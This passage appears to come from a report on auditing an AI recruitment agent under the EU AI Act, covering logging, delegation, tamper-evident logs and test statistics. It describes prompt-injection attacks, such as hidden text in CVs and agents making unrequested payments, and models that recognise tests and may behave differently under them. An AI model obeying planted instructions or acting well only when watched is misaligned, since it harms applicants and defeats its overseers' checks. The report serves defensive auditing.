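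Finally, the auditor would test whether forbidden calls fail, using fictitious applicants and checking the result at the destination. For the four limits, the auditor could try to:

- open a file from another vacancy directly, and then through the search tool
- send a rejection after approving a different one, and send an approved draft after changing its text
- change a fictitious payroll record through the system's own account
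- send a 201st email, and send two emails at the same moment when the counter stands at 199

Each test needs a permitted call beside it, because a broken connection also makes forbidden calls fail.

It is better to send these calls directly to the gate than to ask the model to misbehave. If the model refuses, the rule goes untested, and a replacement model might not refuse. *Sapien* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. It then checks whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal, partly by having another model search for one. A successful search proves that the policy has a gap, but after a failed search a more skilled attacker might still find one.

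### Harm through permitted actions

A gate on tool calls does not examine what the system tells its user. In the tests by Palumbo and colleagues, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final text. The recruitment system's shortlist is also text, and a biased or invented summary of a candidate can influence the recruiter even if the system makes no forbidden tool call.

Calls that a policy permits can also do damage. The banking policy that Yu and colleagues used allowed payments to anyone the customer had paid before. No money reached the attacker, but in 11 of 140 attacked runs with Llama 3.3, the agent followed the hidden instructions and paid earlier payees a total of $41,250. Most of it was sent in four payments of $10,000, in a task where the customer had only asked a question. In the travel test, the same model emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers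 to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The written policy did not forbid this, so even a perfect translation into rules would have allowed the email.

The recruitment system could do something similar with an interview invitation. The limits let it read every file for the sales job and send invitations without approval, so it could copy one candidate's salary or health details into another's invitation without breaking any of the four limits. The company could prevent this with a fixed template that takes data only from the recipient's own application. The template would not stop hidden text in a candidate's CV from making the model rank that candidate first, because the employer bought the system to rank candidates.

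## What must the logs contain?

An auditor can apply the four rules only to events the system has recorded. If the log shows that an email went out but not which draft it contained, nobody can tell whether the recruiter had approved that draft. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs, but it does not list the fields a recruitment system's log needs. Most of that detail would have to come from a European standard that is still a draft.

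### What the Act requires

The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. They must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
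- the provider's monitoring after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for recruitment systems, so it does not explicitly require a record of the recruiter who approves a rejection. But an email to the wrong Anna Novak is arguably a situation in which the system presents a risk, and a log without recipients would not help anyone identify the mistake. On this reading, the recruitment system must log its emails, although the software company could dispute whether almost any particular field is required.

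Article 12 covers what the system must be able to record. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The July 2026 amendments left Articles 12 and 19 unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

None of these provisions expressly prohibits the employer from turning logging off. The software company can prevent this by not including an option to turn it off, or by requiring logging in the instructions for use, which the employer has to follow. Article 13(3)(f) requires those instructions to describe, where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

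### The draft European standard

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish its *AI trustworthiness framework* in May 2027. The draft defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. Its more specific definition for Article 12 is that the logs must let a provider or authority reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

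This is close to what an auditor of the recruitment system wants to know. It implies that the log must identify the version that was running. It also limits which boundaries count. The approval rule is in the instructions for use, so it is part of the intended purpose, but the employer's own cap of 200 emails probably is not. The definition doesn't mention deployers or independent auditors, so an employer that wants a log its own auditor can use should ask for one in the contract.

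The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, explicitly including an expected change that does not occur. A missing approval is therefore an event. Software can record a missing approval only if it checks for one, so the program that checks each email would have to write an entry such as "send(d2) refused, no approval found".

CEN gives these examples of events:

- changes in sensor values, switches and data from connected devices or systems
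- changes in performance, resource use or the accuracy of predictions
- changes in security status
- changes in data storage, quality and integrity

None of the four items in the list is a tool call, but the list is only illustrative, so it does not exclude them. The result of a database search might count as data from a connected system, but an outgoing email does not fit any of the four well. The draft's definitions, general principles and clause headings do not mention tool calls either. A table summarises the events to log, but it is in the part of the draft that standards bodies sell. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows that the clause on events covers hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. A tool call could belong under any of these headings. For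 example, the first call to a newly connected payroll tool could indicate a substantial modification.

Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability its system needs by comparing the hazardous situations it has identified with a table of characteristics. The first is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must remain available until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The provider also keeps reassessing which events to log.

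An auditor can use this to test the choice of events by asking, for each hazard on the company's list, which log entry would reveal that the harm had occurred. In the case of the two brothers who share an email address, a log with only application numbers would show two rejections, each sent to the correct applicant. The company would also have to record the address to discover the problem.

### One log entry, field by field

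In event 6 of the run in the previous section, the system sent rejection d1 to applicant 204 after the recruiter had approved it. The invented log entry below contains what an auditor would need to check that event.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 December 2027, 14:32:07, UTC+1 | Which day's total the email counts towards |
| Run and position | Run 7f3a, event 6 | Whether the run has gaps |
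| Versions | Exact model release, fingerprint of the system prompt, software version 4.2 | Whether this was the system that the provider assessed |
| Tool and arguments | send_email, application 204, draft d1, with fingerprints of the address and text | What the system tried to send, and to whom |
| Result | Mail server accepted message 88121 | Whether the email left, by finding it on the server's own list |
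| Authority | The system's account, acting for recruiter R-17 under permission 5c90 | Whose access rights the system used |
| Rule applied | Approval rule, version 12, result "allow" | Whether the right version of the rule was in force |
| Approval | Event 5, recruiter R-17, 14:01:52, same text fingerprint | Whether the recruiter approved this text before it went out |

The two times are just over thirty minutes apart, which matches the time the recruiter has to cancel an email. The matching fingerprints show that nobody changed the text after she approved it. The entry also refers to the approval by its event number, because the times alone could make the approval appear to come after the email if the approval screen and the mail software run on different machines and one clock is wrong.

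The Agentic AI Foundation recommends recording both what the agent requested and what happened. If the log contained only requests, an email that the mail server rejected would appear to have been sent. A log of only completed actions would omit the refused attempt to send d2, which may be the first sign that the model is skipping approvals.

The arguments to log differ by tool. For the file limit, the entry must include the numbers of both the open vacancy and the vacancy the file belongs to. The second number should come from the applicant database, because the model could get it wrong.

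### What ISO/IEC 24970 and OpenTelemetry cover

The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard connects this specification to the AI Act, so that following the European standard can create a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. The comparison below uses the earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which went to a vote in November 2025.

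Many software developers already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists its field names for generative AI.

| Field in the entry | ISO/IEC draft | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timestamp, with a way to determine the time zone | Start and end of each operation |
| Run and position | Links between events, if needed to manage risk | Identifiers for the trace and conversation |
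| Versions | Only a general source identifier | Model, agent version and system prompt |
| Tool and arguments | General data field | Tool name, call identifier and arguments |
| Result | General data field | Tool result |
| Authority | User identifier, where privacy permits | No field |
| Rule applied | No specific field | No field |
| Approval | Human oversight can trigger an entry | No field |

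The ISO/IEC draft describes a log entry as a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The data can include a complete tool call, and the draft mentions communication between a system and its components as a possible source, but it does not prescribe a format. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, the required information mainly covers errors and how the system handled them, plus context such as times and component identifiers.

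That emphasis is better suited to recording crashes than rule violations. When the recruitment system sends d2 without approval, the mail server reports success and no software error occurs. A company could therefore log every error in detail and still have no record of the breach. The approval rule depends entirely on the order of events, but the draft only recommends that log entries follow that order, where technically feasible.

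The draft's documentation requirements are more useful. Where applicable, the company has to justify how it chooses which events to log and how precise its timestamps are, and specify what happens when logging fails, for example because storage is full. If a recruitment system keeps sending emails while its log is full, it leaves a gap in the record that nobody can fill later. It is safer for the system to stop sending emails when it cannot write a log entry.

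OpenTelemetry describes tool calls much more precisely. It also distinguishes the model the software requested from the one that answered. In its examples, a request for "gpt-4" receives an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the log contained only the requested name, the supplier could replace the model without the change appearing in the log.

However, the entry's last three fields have no counterpart in OpenTelemetry. The software company TinyFish argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions help developers find faults, while an auditor wants to know who authorised an action and within what limits. A provider can add its own fields, but another company's audit software will not recognise them automatically. TinyFish also points out that content capture is off by default, so an employer that never turns it on may have a record that the model wrote a rejection but no copy of the text.

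The conventions also keep changing. They were still in development in May 2026, and the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. An auditor who searched two years of logs using only the new name would miss the older entries, so each entry should record which version of the conventions it follows.

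### Who authorised the action?

If the recruitment system uses one account for all its work, the mail server's log shows the same sender for every rejection, so it does not show which recruiter was responsible.

Many online services already use OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a person allow a program to act for them without giving it their password. The program receives an access token, a digital pass with limited rights, and presents it to the service. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft for the internet standards organisation IETF, applies this method to agents. The token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for, so the mail server can record both.

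The draft also describes tokens that work for only one transaction and become invalid if its details change. A token for draft d1 would not let the system send d2. The log should contain the token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself, because anyone who finds a valid token in the log may be able to use it.

Kasselman requires the agent to obtain a verifiable grant from an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and does not accept a click on an approval screen as sufficient. In the example, the server could send a request to the recruiter's phone and issue the token after she agrees. Evidence of the approval would then come from a service that the recruitment system does not control. If the recruitment system displays the button and records the click itself, a fault could cause it to record a click that never happened.

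A log is harder to interpret when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the recruitment system hands interview booking to a separate calendar agent from another vendor. If Anna Novak's interview disappears, the calendar server may know only that the calendar agent deleted it. The auditor needs four records with the same trace identifier:

| Step | Who records it | What the record should contain |
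|---|---|---|
| The recruiter asks for interviews to fill the sales job | Approval screen | Recruiter, vacancy and the words of the request |
| The recruitment system passes the task on | Recruitment system | The permission it passes on, such as "create interviews for this vacancy" |
| The calendar agent calls the calendar server | Calendar agent | The call, with a reference to the permission |
| The calendar server carries out the call | Calendar server | The request as it arrived, the agent, and the recruiter it acted for |

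*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes records of this type. Each participant records its own behaviour, and the service records the request it received instead of relying on the agent's account. If the recruiter's permission covered only creating interviews, the auditor can compare the records to find where a right to delete them first appears. Permissions can also change during a run, for example when a recruiter grants extra access, so each record should contain the permission in force at that moment.

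No finished standard yet describes such a delegation chain consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent agents acting for people across different kinds of token. The IETF draft *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would add the history of delegations to the token, because the existing field identifies only the immediate actor. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines delegation over several steps with evidence of the user's consent.

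Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone replaces them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed identifying the agent in the request for the user's consent, but the IETF's page for the draft now lists it as expired. For now, the vendors of the recruitment system and the calendar agent have to agree on a format themselves.

Even a complete chain proves only that an action was permitted, and the permission may be broader than what the recruiter wanted. She asks in ordinary language for interviews, and software translates her request into access rights. Kasselman leaves this translation outside the draft's scope. If the resulting token allows the calendar agent to delete appointments, a deletion is technically authorised. The auditor needs the recruiter's original words to judge whether she intended it.

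### Has anyone altered the log?

After a complaint, whoever holds the log may have a reason to change it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. Kasselman would require audit records to be tamper-evident. Such a log relies on hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a text of any length.

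The simplest design is a hash chain. Let H be the hash function and eᵢ the i-th entry. Each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

c₁ = H(e₁), and cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) for every later entry

Changing event 5 in the seven-event run changes c₅, c₆ and c₇. An auditor who has the original c₇ can detect the change by recalculating the chain and comparing the result. But whoever changed event 5 can also recalculate the chain, so that the log looks consistent again. The method therefore works only if someone else, such as an auditor or a timestamping service, holds a copy of the latest hash. How often the employer hands over a copy also matters. If it does so only at midnight, it can rewrite that day's entries undetected until then.

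Checking one old entry in a chain is slow, because the auditor has to process all the later ones. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. For four entries with the hashes h₁ to h₄:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the employer gives the auditor the entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor calculates h₃ from the entry, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares this root with the one the outside party holds. If they match, entry 3 is unchanged. The auditor does not see the contents of the other entries, which may concern other applicants.

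The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for one entry takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose placing records in a "transparency log", to which the operator can only add entries. The log issues a receipt for each record and prevents the operator from showing different auditors different histories.

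None of this proves that the log is complete. In the October example, the mail server had sent 412 rejections and the approval log had matching entries for 409. If a fault had made the other three emails bypass the logging software, the 409 entries would still form a valid Merkle tree, and the employer could use nine hashes to prove that any one of them was in the log. Numbering the entries would expose a deletion, but not an event that was never logged. Hashes also can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. Hashes alone therefore establish neither the accuracy nor the completeness that make up CEN's definition of integrity.

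The auditor still needs the mail server's own list of sent emails to find the missing entries. An unlogged email is unlikely if only the approval gate can use the mail server and the gate writes a log entry before sending each email. An auditor can test this by disconnecting the log's storage and trying to send a rejection to a fictitious applicant.

### How long to keep personal data

A detailed log of a hiring process contains a lot of personal data. It may include CVs, salary expectations and health details, and it shows how quickly each recruiter works. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to this data alongside the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act expressly allow data protection law to change the six-month minimum for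 keeping logs. An employer therefore cannot keep every CV indefinitely just because it might be useful in an audit.

But six months can be too short. Suppose the second Anna Novak receives a rejection by mistake on 6 December 2027 and learns the following September that she had been on the shortlist. If the employer deletes its logs after six months, the record will have been gone since June. The software company must still keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation only describes how the system was supposed to choose recipients and doesn't record what it did that afternoon. Discrimination can take even longer to discover, because an employer that fills five posts a year may not make enough decisions in six months for a pattern to emerge.

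The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, with a minimum of six months. The draft European standard would make this more specific through its rule on irreversible harm, which would cover rejection emails because the employer cannot unsend them. The rule does not set a number of months, so the company has to estimate how long applicants take to discover a mistake and explain that estimate. National time limits for discrimination claims would be a sensible reference point.

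The company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. It might keep the event entries, with application numbers and hashes, for three years, but store CVs and email texts separately and delete them much sooner. OpenTelemetry supports this, since software can store content elsewhere and keep only a reference in the trace.

Separate storage also makes deletion compatible with tamper evidence. Removing an entry from a hash chain makes later checks fail, but deleting a separately stored text leaves its hash in the chain, so the checks still pass. A hash of something easy to guess, such as an email address, offers little privacy, because anyone can hash likely addresses and compare the results. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number together with the text.

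With only the hashes, the auditor can still verify that the recruiter approved the same text that the system sent, but can't tell whether the text contained another applicant's data. Removing names and other personal details from the log also makes it harder to check whether the system treated men and women equally.

### Reasons that the model gives

The log may also contain the model's own explanation, for example that it ranked applicant 231 fourth because she has little sales experience. An auditor should not treat this as a record of why she came fourth, because the model generates the explanation as text and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the ranking. A two-year career gap may have lowered her position even if the explanation mentions only sales experience.

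When the approval gate refuses an email, however, the rule in the log is the actual reason, because the gate is ordinary software that evaluates that rule.

The auditor can test the model's explanation by rerunning the ranking with only the career gap removed. If applicant 231 consistently moves to first place, her sales experience cannot be the whole reason for her ranking. If she stays fourth, the gap probably did not matter much in this case, though another detail in her CV might have.

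The auditor can run this test only if the log contains the exact input, the model version, the system prompt and the settings. OpenTelemetry has fields for all of these. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to return the same result. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor cannot repeat the ranking on the same system.

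The explanation is still worth keeping, labelled as the model's output, because it shows what the recruiter had on her screen when she decided. An auditor can also compare it with the CV. If applicant 231's CV lists eight years in sales, the explanation was wrong, and the recruiter could have noticed.

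## How much can testing prove?

Rerunning one ranking without the career gap can help explain that decision. To show how reliably the recruitment system sends rejections to the right people across thousands of decisions, the software company has to test it against a threshold that the company set beforehand, as Article 9 requires. In the Novak example, the threshold was one misdirected rejection in 4,000, which determines how many tests the company needs.

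### What a clean result supports

Suppose the company runs n independent tests and finds no error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than this bound, n tests would have a more than 95% chance of producing at least one error.

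| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 11,982 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A test plan that allows for one error needs about 19,000 tests to support the threshold of 1 in 4,000. The company measured a rate of 1 in 5,000. If that was one error in 5,000 tests, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,050, so the company has not shown that it meets the threshold, even though the measured rate is below it. An auditor therefore needs the number of tests and errors as well as the rate.

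The same calculation applies to published results. The technology site The Decoder reported that hidden instructions on web pages never succeeded against the model Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%. If a developer reports 0% without the number of tests, readers cannot calculate a bound, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that the developer may have rounded a small failure rate down to 0%.

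A 95% bound also leaves some risk. A product with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 4,000 would pass 11,982 tests without an error about one time in twenty. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that regulators must explicitly accept this risk. Its method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that tends to overestimate the failure rate. With that formula, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million error-free tests instead of 2,995, so a certificate should state which formula it relies on.

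A few hundred tests give an auditor good evidence about common faults but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a set of 520 tests, the size of a well-known safety benchmark. If the auditor starts out considering error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, 520 clean tests lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, while one error in the 520 raises it to 61%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean tests lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

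Harder tests can replace many easy ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and one time in ten against a safe one. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts. The software company could similarly concentrate its tests on applicants with duplicate names. If 1 application in 50 has a duplicate name and only duplicates cause misdirected emails, an overall rate of 1 in 4,000 corresponds to 1 in 80 among duplicates, and 239 clean tests are enough to rule that out. But this works only if nothing else misdirects an email, and the case of the brothers who shared an address had already shown that something else can.

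### Errors add up over a run

A low violation rate per step can become a high one over a whole run. If a system stays within its limits on 99.9% of steps, and the steps are independent, about 4.9% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will contain at least one violation. An employer with twenty such runs a day would average about one run with a violation per day. Reducing the rate to 1 run in 1,000 would require the system to break a limit on no more than about 1 step in 50,000.

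*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explains that steps in a run are rarely independent, because each step depends on earlier ones and components that share a model tend to fail together. Without independence, the share of runs with a violation could range from 0.1%, if the same few runs go wrong at every step, to 5%, if each violation falls in a different run. The company can avoid this problem by counting whole runs. If 2,995 separate runs contain no violation, the upper bound on that share is 1 run in 1,000, however the steps within a run affect each other.

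This arithmetic applies to behaviour that varies, such as the model's choices. If ordinary software blocks every unapproved rejection, sending it the same forbidden call 2,995 times proves little more than sending it once.

### Thousands of tests, a few dozen cases

The runs themselves also have to be independent. Suppose the company reports 3,000 clean tests, but they consist of 30 applications that it ran 100 times each. Survey statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size:

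effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only 59 independent tests, which is enough to rule out an error rate of 5% but not 0.1%. An auditor cannot estimate ρ from a test series without errors, so a cautious one would count only the 30 applications, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate.

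Attack tests show how strong the correlation can be. The technology site VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating software through a graphical interface. A single attempt to plant an instruction succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. Attacks must have succeeded at once in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others.

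The bound also applies only to the kind of cases the company sampled. If the company tested the system on neatly typed CVs for sales jobs, even 30,000 tests without a failure provide little evidence of how it will handle scanned certificates from nurses applying to a hospital.

### Success once and success every time

When a system attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for agents that operate a computer still mostly report single runs. Pass^k is the more relevant measure for a recruitment system, because successful runs don't help an applicant who receives the wrong email.

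If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate is pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

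Recent models still show a wide gap between the two measures. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54.2% right at least once, but only 31.2% right all three times. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents failed every task at least once, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 11.1% of the tasks right all three times. Variation also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on tasks where the correct decision was to stop.

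The broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline customer service tasks and 165 research tasks that required web browsing and work with files. Each model attempted each task five times. The study scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes out of five score 0.36. All the models, including the newest, had low consistency scores, and overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

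Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents coped well with simulated server failures, but many did worse on rephrased requests. Two recruiters who ask for the same shortlist in different words may therefore get different candidates.

Agents can also act differently each time they run the same test. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents answering questions used between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs. One successful test may have missed the sequence that contains the fault. Repeating each case helps, although it cannot replace testing new cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for a small open-weight model, a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of twenty runs for about 7.5% of prompts, and that at least three runs were needed to reach 95% agreement.

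### Attackers who adapt

A statistical bound assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker looks for the one input in 10,000 that works. The software developer Willison (2026) made this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to plant instructions. The formula would put the attacks' success rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who had already tried.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt normally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. This matters in recruitment, because a recruiter who reads only the system's summary would miss such an attack.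 Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that 27.1% of attempts with hidden instructions succeeded in a 2025 competition with older models, but the tasks differed, so the lower rates in the later competition do not measure progress.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks that worked well in such competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer. Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with attacks that an opponent developed against its models. The extra safeguards in the table inspect tool results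 for hidden instructions, and in the browser they can also block actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without and with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

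The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. A better attacker increased the success rate sixfold. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

Anthropic considers its coding tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A job applicant usually cannot see how an employer has set up its system. But if hundreds of employers use the same product, someone could practise on a trial copy and then send them all the CV that worked.

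OpenAI's own figures also show that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on its type. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 an automated attacker got past GPT-5.6 Sol with about 0.05% of direct requests, but with 3.77% of instructions hidden in content. The recruitment system is exposed to hidden instructions whenever it opens a CV.

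### Errors in the tests themselves

A test result is only as reliable as its scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) checked 17 agent benchmarks against two conditions: an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the scoring should record a success only if the agent completed the task.

Rabanser and colleagues took their airline tasks from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those 24, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. In its system card, Anthropic corrects a labelling mistake made by the security company that ran its attack tests. Because a default setting had changed, the company had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when the models had been using extended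 reasoning.

Small scoring errors matter most when violations are rare. If an automated judge misses half of all violations, 2,995 clean tests rule out a rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the judge raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 tests, the 11,982 tests for the Novak threshold produce about 120 false alarms, and someone has to read them all. A system exactly at the threshold would produce about three real errors in the same tests. For misdirected emails, the company can avoid using a judge by comparing the recipients on the mail server with the correct list.

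### When the model recognises a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reported that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, though imperfectly, using the internal activity of each of six models. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises one experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 35%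 for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

An unsafe model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, just as a safe model would. Passing is then no evidence of safety, and running more tests of the same kind adds nothing, though a failure is still informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

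For the recruitment system, testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as an applicant called "Test Person" or an empty calendar, and mix fictitious applications into ordinary work. They can also compare the test runs with logs from live use. To test the approval gate, they can send forbidden calls straight to it, which avoids the problem of the model recognising a test.

### Why the provider's results may not carry over

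The software company tests the product with its own prompts, tools and data. The employer may use different ones, and a different model from the one named may answer its requests. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, a safety filter redirected about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, but all the successful attacks went through the older model. An employer whose requests trigger the filter more or less often would get a different result from the same product.

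The way a model is connected to other software can matter as much. VentureBeat reports that attackers usually defeated Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface but failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If the software company tested its product with a direct connection to the applicant database, but the employer has the system click through an old HR program, the attack results no longer apply.

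Some evidence carries over. If the employer runs the same version of the approval gate with the same rules, the company's tests of the gate are still relevant, but the employer has to check that no new tool bypasses the gate.

### An acceptance test for the recruitment system

Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to test the system before using it, but a short acceptance test can show whether the product works in the employer's own configuration. The hypothetical test below takes about 750 runs, most of which a script can start and score. Before testing, the employer writes down and dates the pass criteria. It then runs the test with its own tools and settings, a mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes, and past job applications with altered personal details.

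| Part | What the employer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Sends forbidden calls directly to the gate, each with a permitted one beside it | Every forbidden call fails and every permitted call works |
| Recipients | Sends 300 rejections based on different applications, half with duplicate names or shared addresses | No email reaches the wrong person |
| Repetition | Gives the system 20 ordinary tasks, each in five different wordings | No run breaks a limit, and at least 18 tasks succeed all five times |
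| Faults | Interrupts the mail server or database during 50 runs | No applicant receives an email twice, and every email has a log entry |
| Hidden instructions | Submits 30 CVs in a clean and a doctored copy, five times each | No forbidden action, no email with another applicant's data, and no doctored copy on the shortlist in three or more runs if its clean copy never was |
| Scoring | Adds ten deliberately misdirected emails to the results | The scoring script finds all ten |

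The recipients test has a 95% chance of catching a fault that misdirects 1 email in 100. It cannot confirm the software company's threshold of 1 in 4,000, which is forty times stricter. If the employer had used 300 ordinary applications, it would have had only a 45% chance of catching the fault at its original rate of 1 in 500. The duplicates improve those odds because the known fault occurs with them.

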